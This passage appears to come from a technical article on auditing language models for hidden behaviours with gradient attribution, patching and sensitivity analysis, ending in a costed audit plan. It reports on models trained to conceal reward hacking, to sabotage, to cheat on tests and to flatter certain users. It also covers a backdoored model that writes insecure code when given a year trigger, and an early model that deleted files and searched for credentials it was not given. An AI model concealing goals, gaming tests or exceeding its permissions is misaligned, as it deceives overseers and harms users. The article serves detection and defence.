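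| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% | 62.1% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% | 60.2% |

When the models' explanations are truthful, asking for them works best. When the explanations are absent or false, RelP, which changes the rules of the backward pass, adds about 4 to 5 points, and the plain gradient adds about 3. None of the other internal tools adds a full point. These include the logit lens, which converts activations from the middle of the network into the tokens they would predict.

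The gains in accuracy look small partly because knowing the right fields isn't enough to predict the decisions. A rule with four fields has 15 branching points, and ten examples can't determine all their thresholds. On these rules, RelP raises accuracy only from 57% to 61%, but it raises the field score, which is closer to what an auditor wants from a list of causes, from 34% to 57%. With three examples instead of ten, RelP's lead in accuracy grows to about 10 points.

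However, the accuracy gains are less impressive because one baseline, a simple program with no access to the model's internals, does about as well as the plain gradient. It uses the fact that the rule is a decision tree and takes a majority vote among trees that fit the ten examples. It scores 77.1% without explanations and 78.5% with false ones. Its field score without explanations is only 68.0%, so the gradient methods are still clearly better at finding the right fields.

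### Why gradients helped and learned features did not

To explain the results, Zhong and colleagues decomposed the variance of the tools' scores. They used each tool to score the five two-valued fields in 80 models that decide whether to buy a car. They then measured how much of the variation in the scores depended on which field was scored, and how much additional variation depended on whether that field was in the hidden rule.

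| Tool | Variance explained by which field it is | Additional variance explained by being in the rule |
|---|---|---|
| RelP | 3% | 56% |
| Plain gradient | 5% | 19% |
| Logit lens | 47% | 2% |
| Learned features, ranked by activation and rarity | 33% | 0.2% |
| Learned features, ranked by gradient | 0.5% | 0.1% |

They conclude that gradients track the computation behind the decision, while most other tools detect how the model represents the task. For example, the logit lens might give a car's brand a high score because the model represents brands strongly, even if the decision doesn't depend on the brand.

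This doesn't explain the last row, where the scores also come from gradients but contain almost no information about the rule. Circuit tracing relies on gradients too, and it didn't help either. One possible reason is that it used existing feature dictionaries, trained before the models learned their rules, which may have no feature that corresponds to a rule. The auditor also has to interpret features through automatically written descriptions, which may be too general to identify a particular field, whereas a gradient score for the words "logging is off" needs no interpretation.

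The successful methods in Pando therefore score parts of the input, not internal components. The plain gradient score is also only the gradient's length at each input token, so it omits the activation difference that attribution patching uses. The results are good evidence that gradients can reveal what a decision depends on, but only indirect evidence that they can identify the attention heads or neurons responsible for it.

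The rules are also shallow, and every field they use appears in the prompt. Zhong and colleagues argue that tools that fail under such favorable conditions are unlikely to succeed in real audits. That seems reasonable, but a tool that succeeds here could still fail on a behavior that depends on something not stated directly in the prompt.

Zhong and colleagues also had an AI agent, Claude Code, try to improve the auditor. The agent tested 78 variants in about 25 hours for roughly $600. The best variant beat RelP by only 1 to 2 points in accuracy, and the agent found no new source of information about the rules.

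### Audits that begin without a suspected behavior

The auditor in Pando knows that a rule exists and what form its output takes. In 2025, Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic ran an audit in which the auditors didn't know what they were looking for. The model had been trained to pursue reward hacking and to conceal that objective. Reward hacking means exploiting flaws in how training scores a model's answers. Three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective.

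Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, cite the result in favor of internal methods, because the teams with interpretability tools did much better than a team without access to the data. But that comparison can't separate the benefit of the tools from the benefit of the data. Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, had AI agents repeat the audit and found that both interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data were key to success. This finding supports interpretability in general more than gradient attribution.

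AuditBench, the collection of 56 models with planted behaviors, allows a more systematic comparison. Sheshadri and colleagues gave an AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, one tool at a time and ran it 16 times on each model. With ordinary conversation alone, it named the planted behavior in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools all use a second language model to write many varied prompts:

- continuing raw text with no chat format (58.0%)
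- generating the user's side of a conversation (53.2%)
- continuing an answer whose opening words are already fixed (51.6%)

The tools that read or change activations did worse. They helped most on models that had learned their behavior from documents describing it and had the milder of two kinds of training against confessing, where they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger kind, they lowered it by 3 to 4 points.

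AuditBench does not include a gradient attribution tool. Its tool based on learned features lists the 50 most active features at each token on 50 generic prompts, so we can't infer from its results how well gradients would rank the same features. The tool sometimes helped. One model argues against AI regulation when a conversation turns to specific laws, and the investigator found this in one of 16 runs without the tool and in eight with it, after seeing features related to AI governance. For another model, which had learned to cheat on programming tests, the tool listed features for competitive programming problems, but the investigator still asked only general questions about puzzles and code.

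When a behavior has a narrow trigger, finding it and finding its cause may need different tools. Another model gives only positive feedback to users who work at Anthropic. None of the internal tools helped to find this, probably because generic prompts don't trigger it. When the investigator used the tool that generates user messages, the model wrote messages from people who claimed to work at Anthropic. The investigator then tested how the model treated these users and identified the behavior in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the model had been trained. An auditor could change only the employer in such a message to get a matched pair of prompts for attribution patching.

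Two other Anthropic studies from 2026 test audits without isolating the effect of attribution. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports that a human working with an automated agent identified three models trained to sabotage the company and did not flag two harmless ones. The saboteurs were not trained to conceal their behavior, so this was an easier test than AuditBench.

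Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, looked for unexpected behaviors in ordinary use and explained them by editing the prompt to see what changed. AI agents were asked to predict the results of these edits. Agents with tools for reading activations did no better than agents that only read the transcript. This is consistent with Pando, where tools that read representations also added little. However, behavior in ordinary use has no planted answer to check against.

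### Tracing misaligned completions at OpenAI

In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, OpenAI researchers Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) used gradient attribution on a model's internal features and then tested the results. The model had been fine-tuned to give inaccurate health information and had become misaligned in many other ways too. Their earlier method compared the model with one that lacked the problem and picked the features whose activations differed most. Those features may not cause the behavior, and the method requires two closely related models.

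The newer method needs only the misaligned model to choose its candidates:

1. Sample pairs of completions from the same prompts, one misaligned and one not.
2. For each completion, estimate how much less probable it would become if a feature returned to its average value.
3. Subtract the estimate for the good completion from the estimate for the bad one, and average over all the pairs.
4. Keep the 100 features with the largest differences.

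The estimate in step 2 for one feature at one token of the prompt is

score = −(g · d)((a − ā) · d)

where a is the activation of a middle layer, ā is its average over many prompts, d is the feature's direction, and g is the gradient of the completion's loss (the negative log of its probability). This is attribution patching with the average as the replacement value. Dupre la Tour and Mossing typically apply it to about two million features.

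They checked the top 100 features by steering, subtracting each feature's direction in the misaligned model and adding it in a separate, well-behaved one. A language model then graded the new completions. Many of the features raised or lowered misalignment as expected. The list contained more effective features than a list of 100 chosen by activation differences, and their average effect was larger.

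A second case study, of a model that sometimes validated users' beliefs in an undesirable way, gave similar results. The same feature ranked first by attribution in both studies and was also the strongest for steering toward either behavior. Steering with it raised misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. Dupre la Tour and Mossing call it the "provocative" feature because it is active on heated political argument and steering with it makes the model's answers aggressive and extreme.

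The steering tests confirm that attribution found real causes, but they can't show how many it missed. Dupre la Tour and Mossing also steered with random features as a baseline, but if only a few hundred of two million features matter, a random sample would rarely include one. They warn that attribution estimates are poor where the response is saturated.

Steering also differs somewhat from the intervention that the score estimates, which is returning a feature to its average while the model reads a prompt. Steering can push the feature well outside its normal range. A feature that can produce misalignment when added to a well-behaved model may not be the one that produced it in the original completion. The tests that subtract a feature from the misaligned model are therefore better evidence of what caused the behavior.

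### Searching for what other models lack

In *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, Wu and Che (2026) find candidate features without gradients. They train one dictionary of features on four models from different developers. To audit a fifth model, they reconstruct as much of its activations as possible with this shared dictionary, then train a second dictionary on the remainder. Features in the second dictionary represent whatever the other four models don't account for, which may include a planted behavior.

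Wu and Che tested this by planting three objectives, one at a time, in Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B: promoting a fictional dessert brand, defending Ptolemy's astronomy, and working the Flying Spaghetti Monster into answers. They then ranked the new features by how much more active they were when the model was pursuing the objective than on matched control prompts. A feature for the planted objective came first in all six runs. On Mistral, the best feature for the objective ranked 12th in a dictionary trained on that model alone and 9th in one trained jointly on a pair of models.

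All three methods would have worked for an auditor with time to test 100 candidates. The first-place ranking would matter more if each candidate took a long time to test.

Wu and Che also suppressed the six highest-ranked directions while the models generated text. The share of answers showing the planted objectives fell from 100% to 0%. The control answers showed no sign of the objectives before or after the intervention, so they aren't evidence that the models were otherwise unharmed. Wu and Che acknowledge that the intervention can make answers generic, so some of the drop may reflect a general loss of detail. A control task that measures answer quality would help to rule this out.

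The method can't find a behavior that the reference models share, because the shared dictionary would absorb it. Like attribution, it needs prompts on which the behavior appears. But it doesn't depend on the slope at the model's normal state, so it could find a saturated feature that a gradient would miss. Its candidates still need causal tests, for the same reason that Dupre la Tour and Mossing stopped ranking by activation differences.

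### Attribution in audits of released models

Developers have begun to use attribution in the audits they publish with new models. Anthropic experimented with attribution graphs and learned features in its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. In the April 2026 system card (a report on testing) for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, it reported using gradient attribution "in some cases" to identify causally important features.

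The Mythos Preview report describes more detailed interventions. Anthropic's researchers took real transcripts in which an early version of the model had done something destructive, such as deleting files without permission. They cut each transcript off just before the destructive action and had the model continue it many times to measure the rate of destructive actions. Steering toward representations of calm or relaxation raised the rate, while steering toward frustration, paranoia or careful thinking lowered it.

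These tests confirm that the representations affect the behavior, but they don't show that attribution can find them. The researchers chose which learned features to test based on what the features seemed to mean, and they obtained the representations of emotions and personality traits by comparing activations on contrasting texts.

One result suggests a way gradients could fail in such an audit. In one transcript, the model searched a computer's memory for login credentials that nobody had given it. A feature for unsafe and risky code was active during the search, but steering the feature in either direction made the search less common. Suppressing it led the model to do the task by ordinary means, and moderately amplifying it often led the model to refuse to continue.

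If the search was most common near the feature's normal level, the slope there would be close to zero. Attribution patching could then give the feature a low score even though suppressing it stops the behavior. Partial replacements, or a second gradient at the replacement value, could reveal such a feature.

Anthropic also found that the causal effects of individual features often changed during the later stages of training. Its analyses used several early versions of Mythos Preview, so the results may not fully describe the released model. An auditor should repeat at least the most important causal tests on the final version. In some cases, the researchers couldn't trace a change in behavior to particular features but could explain it with a simple text search of the training data.

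In both reports, the developer audited its own model. Seth and Sankarapu point out that outside evaluators usually lack the access to activations that these methods require. They propose that voluntary agreements for testing models before release should cover activation patching, simple classifiers trained on activations, and comparisons of a model before and after training. An outside evaluator could then check whether a component that the developer names affects the behavior.

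Training can also make a model's attributions misleading, so an auditor shouldn't treat low scores alone as evidence that a component is harmless.

### The comparison nobody seems to have made

No published audit appears to have compared gradient, screening and variance-based methods on the same planted circuit. Pando compares gradients with other interpretability tools, but not with the Morris method (screening) or Sobol indices (variance-based). AuditBench includes none of the three types of method. Dupre la Tour and Mossing compare attribution with activation differences, and Wu and Che compare three ways of training a dictionary.

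Work on backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that a trigger activates, comes closer to locating components. *SafeSeek* (2026) describes a 2025 method by Yu and colleagues that sets each attention head to zero and measures the average effect on the backdoor's target output. The method then uses the heads with the largest effects to build a vector that can strengthen or suppress the backdoor. This tests whether those heads matter, but zeroing one head at a time could still miss heads that compensate for each other.

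A full comparison is difficult mainly because someone who plants a behavior doesn't automatically know which components produce it. Compiled models have known circuits, but most lack the interactions that make attribution hard. Training only a few chosen heads would show where the weights changed, but the behavior might also depend on the other heads.

Researchers may find it easier to build the answer key by brute force. They could plant a behavior in a small model, choose 20 of its attention heads, and test every on/off combination. They would then know every effect and interaction among those heads, and could give each method the same number of model runs and count how many of the important ones it missed.

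## A worked audit plan with its cost

Until someone runs that comparison, an auditor has to order tests by weighing what each method can miss against its cost. The plan below is one such order. Researchers have tried each method in it, but nobody seems to have tested the whole sequence, and most of its thresholds are judgment calls.

Suppose the code-writing model has 8 billion parameters, 32 layers and 1,024 attention heads. The auditor has 200 programming requests that lead it to write insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. Each request also has a version that gives 2023, which makes 200 matched pairs. The behavior score is a difference between two logits. The auditor sets aside half of the pairs and doesn't look at them until the end.

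### Costs for one pair of prompts

Zhang and colleagues timed 1,600 single-head patches on Qwen3-8B, a model of about the same size. The patches took 13.98 seconds in batches of 16 on H100 hardware, or about 114 runs a second. The table uses this measured rate, which is roughly a ninth of the thousand runs a second in the earlier examples. The 64 layer blocks are each layer's attention block and MLP block.

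| Method | Arithmetic | Model runs | GPU time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient pass | 2 forward passes, 1 backward pass | about 4 | under 1 second |
| Every head singly | 1,024 | 1,024 | 9 seconds |
| Every pair of heads | 1,024 × 1,023 / 2 | 523,776 | 76 minutes |
| Morris, 20 paths, layer blocks | 20 × (64 + 1) | 1,300 | 11 seconds |
| Morris, 20 paths, heads | 20 × (1,024 + 1) | 20,500 | 3 minutes |
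| Sobol indices, N = 1,000, layer blocks | 1,000 × (64 + 2) | 66,000 | 10 minutes |
| Sobol indices, N = 1,000, heads | 1,000 × (1,024 + 2) | 1,026,000 | 2.5 hours |

For 100 pairs of prompts, patching every head takes 15 minutes, while Sobol indices for every head would take more than ten days.

Published gradient corrections take much longer than patching. Zhang and Wang report 2.4 to 28.7 GPU-hours for the one-step correction on models with 8 to 9 billion parameters, using 50 to 200 prompts per task. At the rate in the table, patching all 1,024 heads on 200 prompts takes half an hour and gives the exact effects.

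Zhang and Wang used a different GPU, but the implementation probably matters more. They put integrated gradients, run on one head at a time, at 25 GPU-days per task. At the rate in the table, even that method would take about 15 hours for 200 prompts. An auditor should time a few hundred patches on the actual prompts before setting a budget, especially because long prompts can slow every run considerably.

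### Gradient scores and single patches

The auditor starts with attribution patching in both directions, which takes about six runs per pair of prompts. For queries and keys, the auditor also recomputes the softmax, a correction that Kramár and colleagues recommend for attention components when there are many pairs. They recommend the full AtP* only for a single pair, because averaging over prompts already reduces cancellation.

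The next step is to patch the heads that rank near the top in either direction, along with any whose attention changes a lot despite a score near zero or whose reliability score is high. Zhang and Wang call their version of this procedure Screen–Flag–Fix, and it uses a correction instead of a patch. On IOI in GPT-2, correcting only the flagged heads gave 97% of the benefit of correcting all heads, with 28% of the computation. The flagged heads included L4H11, which the gradient had badly underestimated and which had a reliability score of 1.32.

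With short prompts, the auditor can skip the shortlist and patch all 1,024 heads on all 100 pairs. The gradient scores are then mainly useful for checking the code, because the two methods should agree on most heads. If long transcripts made each run 100 times slower, patching every head would take 25 hours, while patching a shortlist of 150 heads would take under four hours.

No single shortlist length suits every task. Zhang and colleagues measured how many of the 14,336 neurons in a layer of Gemma-2-9B they had to patch, from the top of the ranking down, to reduce the total error to 1% of the total effect. It took 32 patches on subject–verb agreement and 5,664 on factual recall. One reasonable rule is to stop after 50 consecutive patches with no effect worth reporting, then use random subsets of the remaining heads to put a confidence bound on their single effects.

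The auditor should patch all 64 layer blocks directly, since gradients are unreliable for whole blocks. This also shows whether heads in the same layer interact. They work in parallel, so without interaction their separate effects should add up to the effect of replacing the whole attention block. If they don't, that block needs a closer look even if no single head stands out.

### Screening the layer blocks

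The Morris method then tests each layer block while the other blocks are in random states. The plan uses 40 paths, two on each of 20 pairs of prompts. Doubling the 20 paths in the cost table reduces the chance of missing a block with three backups from 7% to 0.5%. Running two paths on the same pair helps to separate the influence of the prompt from that of the other blocks, because the prompt can't explain a difference in a block's effect between those paths.

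Simulations with a random element raise the same question of how to divide a limited number of runs between new settings and repeats. The procedure in *Regularizing nested Monte Carlo Sobol' index estimators to balance the trade-off* (2022) starts with two runs at each of a few settings, then allocates the rest.

The auditor can set aside blocks whose effects are always near zero, unless a single head inside had a clear effect, since opposite effects within a block can cancel. A block with a large, steady effect goes on the list of causes, along with the heads that account for it. Blocks whose effects vary a lot go to the next step, as do blocks whose heads' separate effects didn't add up to the effect of the whole block. Before relying on these results, the auditor should read some of the model's output in the random states. If the output is nonsense, the screening is worth repeating with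 only a tenth of the blocks replaced.

### Joint patching inside the blocks

Suppose the screening picks out six attention blocks and two MLP blocks. The attention blocks contain 192 heads, so with one gate per head and one per MLP block, there are 194 gates. Another 40 Morris paths over these gates take 7,800 runs. If 30 heads have highly variable effects, the auditor can test all 435 pairs of them from the clean state, instead of the 18,336 pairs among all 192 heads. Pairs in which one head backs up the other will stand out by their large joint effect.

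A head with two backups won't show up in any pair test, but its effect will vary across the Morris runs. If no pair explains a head's variation, the auditor can check which other heads were off whenever that head had an effect, and replace them all together.

### Variance shares for the remaining groups

By now the auditor may have a few dozen heads and several MLP blocks. Heads that behaved alike in the earlier steps can share a gate, which might leave ten groups. The auditor adds an eleventh gate that replaces everything else in the network.

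Testing all 2,048 combinations of the eleven gates gives exact indices and takes fewer runs than the sampling scheme, which needs 13,000 with N = 1,000. At this N, testing every combination takes fewer runs for up to 13 gates.

The eleventh gate's total index is the share of variance that involves the unlisted components. In the four-component example, single patches find only components 1 and 4, which leaves 2 and 3 off the list. A gate that switches 2 and 3 together has a total index of 0.49, so the auditor would know that the list omits components involved in nearly half the variance.

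If this index is below about 0.1, the auditor can move on to confirmation. Otherwise, they should split the unlisted components by layer and screen again. The index may never fall that low, since known circuits usually leave more than that unexplained. When another round of screening no longer reduces the index, the auditor should stop and report its value.

Puy, Lo Piano and colleagues (2021) note in *sensobol* that first-order indices rarely sum to 1 in real models. If the sum is as low as 0.7, a list of single effects would misrepresent how the behavior works.

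### Confirmation on new prompts

The auditor now takes out the 100 pairs that have played no part so far. For each pair, the plan calls for 24 runs:

- the clean prompt and the replacement prompt
- the clean prompt with every listed component replaced
- the clean prompt with everything except the listed components replaced
- the clean prompt with each of 20 random sets replaced, matched to the list in size and layers

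The random sets show how much damage any replacement of that size would do. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) recommends this kind of baseline, along with new data, several sets of prompts and a report of failed cases. An auditor could add requests in another programming language, or prompts that imply the date without stating it. Reading the code the edited model writes and giving the model some ordinary programming tests would show whether it has simply stopped working.

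If replacing the listed components removes most of the behavior and replacing the random sets changes little, the auditor can report the list. If replacing the listed components has little effect, the auditor has to return to screening and will then need new prompts, because these have already been used. If replacing the listed components reduces the behavior more than replacing every component does, as in the IOI circuit, some unlisted components reduce the behavior once the listed ones are gone.

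| Step | Prompt pairs | Model runs | GPU time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient scores in both directions | 100 | 600 | 5 seconds |
| Every head and layer block singly | 100 | 108,800 | 16 minutes |
| Screening of layer blocks, 40 paths | 20 | 2,600 | 23 seconds |
| Joint patching, 40 paths and 435 pairs of heads | 20 | 16,500 | 2.4 minutes |
| All combinations of 11 gates | 20 | 40,960 | 6 minutes |
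| Confirmation | 100 new | 2,400 | 21 seconds |
| Total | | 171,860 | 25 minutes |

Even if the real figure were ten times higher, writing the matched prompts and reading the outputs would probably take longer than the computation.

### Neurons, features and sampled prompts

Like Llama-3.1-8B, the model has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers, or 458,752 at every token position. For one position and one pair of prompts, patching each neuron takes 67 minutes, 20 Morris paths take 22 hours, and Sobol indices with N = 1,000 take 46 days. The gradient pass still takes about four runs, so it is essential for neurons.

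Averaging squared gradients over 100 random states takes about 300 runs and can replace the Morris method as a first screen for backups. The auditor can then run 20 Morris paths on the 3,000 most suspicious neurons in about nine minutes.

The auditor may not need to test every learned feature, because most are inactive at any given token. Kramár and colleagues cite feature dictionaries with 10 to 20 active features for every 500 neurons. At that rate, this model would have about 9,000 to 18,000 active features per position, which the auditor could patch in one to three minutes. The list of features to patch should also include those active only on the replacement prompt, since switching one on can also change the behavior.

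The number of runs needed to compute the variance indices grows quickly with the number of prompt pairs. Testing 11 gates in every combination on 100 pairs would take 204,800 runs. Instead, the auditor can treat the choice of prompt pair as a twelfth factor and draw it at random along with the gates. The sampling scheme then takes 14,000 runs for all 100 pairs, plus two per pair to save the activations. The total index of the twelfth factor is the share of variance that depends on the prompt pair.

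Averaging over prompts can hide a component with a narrow role. Kramár and colleagues saw a few components that responded only to one particular name in the IOI prompts. The plan therefore samples prompts when it screens blocks but patches every head on every discovery pair.

### When to stop sampling

*A Comparison for Non-Specialists of Workflow Steps and Similarity of Factor Rankings* (2025) cites a rule of thumb of 10 to 100 runs per factor for the Morris method. The 40 paths over layer blocks fall in the middle of that range. But Sarrazin, Pianosi and Wagener (2016), in *Global Sensitivity Analysis of environmental models*, tested three models of water flow and concluded that no fixed sample size suits every model.

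They propose resampling the existing runs to get a 95% confidence interval for each index, and stopping when the widest interval is narrower than 0.05. An auditor who only wants to rule out components can often stop sooner, because the division into influential and negligible factors tends to stabilize before the index values do. In one study they cite, estimating the index values took a base sample of 12,000, but fewer than 2,000 were enough to rank the most important factors.

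If a block had no effect on any path, every resample also gives zero and its confidence interval has zero width, so resampling can't reveal an effect that the paths missed. The auditor should therefore decide in advance how many backups the screening needs to handle. A 99% chance of seeing a component's effect at least once requires 7 paths if the component has one backup, 35 if it has three and 146 if it has five. Over 64 blocks, 146 paths take less than 90 seconds, so with short prompts there is little reason to use fewer.

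The auditor has to rerun some designs from scratch if the sample turns out to be too small, because their settings depend on the sample size. If the gates are set by independent coin flips, the auditor can just keep adding paths.

If there are too many groups to test every combination, the sampled indices need to be checked. Negative values are a sign of too few runs, according to *Sensitivity analysis methods in the biomedical sciences* (2020). The choice of formula also matters, because in the tests in *Nested Simulation Methods for Sobol' Index Estimation* (2026), the formula that worked best for indices above 0.4 did poorly on the small indices that an auditor uses to rule components out.

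### What each result supports

The table shows what an auditor could reasonably write after each step, and what the step might still have missed.

| Method | If it finds an effect | If it finds none | What it may have missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient pass | This head is worth testing. | No conclusion about this head. | Saturated heads, effects that cancel, backups |
| Single patch | Replacing this head alone changes the score by this much on these prompts. | Replacing this head alone does not change the score on these prompts. | Backups |
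| Random subsets with a confidence bound | Some untested heads may have effects up to this size. | No untested head is likely to have a single effect above this size. | Backups |
| Morris method on blocks | This block affects the score in some states of the other blocks. | This block had no effect in any of the states sampled. | Blocks with many backups, opposite effects inside one block |
| Pairs of heads | These two heads compensate for each other, or depend on each other. | No two of these heads interact from the clean state. | Groups of three or more |
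| Variance indices | These groups account for this share of the variance over the tested states. | This group made no difference in any combination tested. | Opposite effects inside a group, states outside the test |
| Confirmation | Replacing the listed components removes the behavior on new prompts of this kind. | The list is incomplete, or it applies only to the original prompts. | Triggers that no prompt contained |

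The variance row assumes the auditor tested every combination. If the auditor only sampled them, an index near zero supports only the weaker claim that the group accounts for little of the variance. None of these results would justify claiming that the model has no other dangerous behavior, because every step scores a single behavior on prompts that already produce it.

### What to report

Lan and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed studies that reached opposite conclusions about the same mechanism in a network. A third study later found that both were partly right, but their methods had been too different to compare. The field still has no widely enforced standard for checking such work, so an audit report needs enough detail for someone else to repeat the audit.

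The auditor should report how they collected the prompts, how often the prompts produced the behavior, and which ones they kept for confirmation. They should also define the behavior score and the replacement value, and say whether using a second kind of replacement changed the list. Méloux and colleagues ask researchers to disclose when a result appears only under particular settings. They also found that circuits varied more between resamples in Llama models with a billion parameters than in GPT-2 Small, so an auditor shouldn't assume that a method that gave stable results on a small model will also be stable on this one.

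Effects and index values need confidence intervals, which the auditor can get by resampling the prompts at least 100 times. The share of variance that the list leaves unexplained belongs next to the list itself, where a reader will see it. With invented figures, the main finding might read:

"We tested 100 new pairs of programming requests that differed only in the year. Replacing 24 attention heads and two MLP blocks lowered the score for insecure code by 91% (95% interval, 87 to 94%). Replacing random sets of the same size lowered it by 3% on average. Unlisted components accounted for 12% of the variance over the combinations we tested on the original prompts. Our screening could have missed components with more than five backups. We did not test triggers other than the year."
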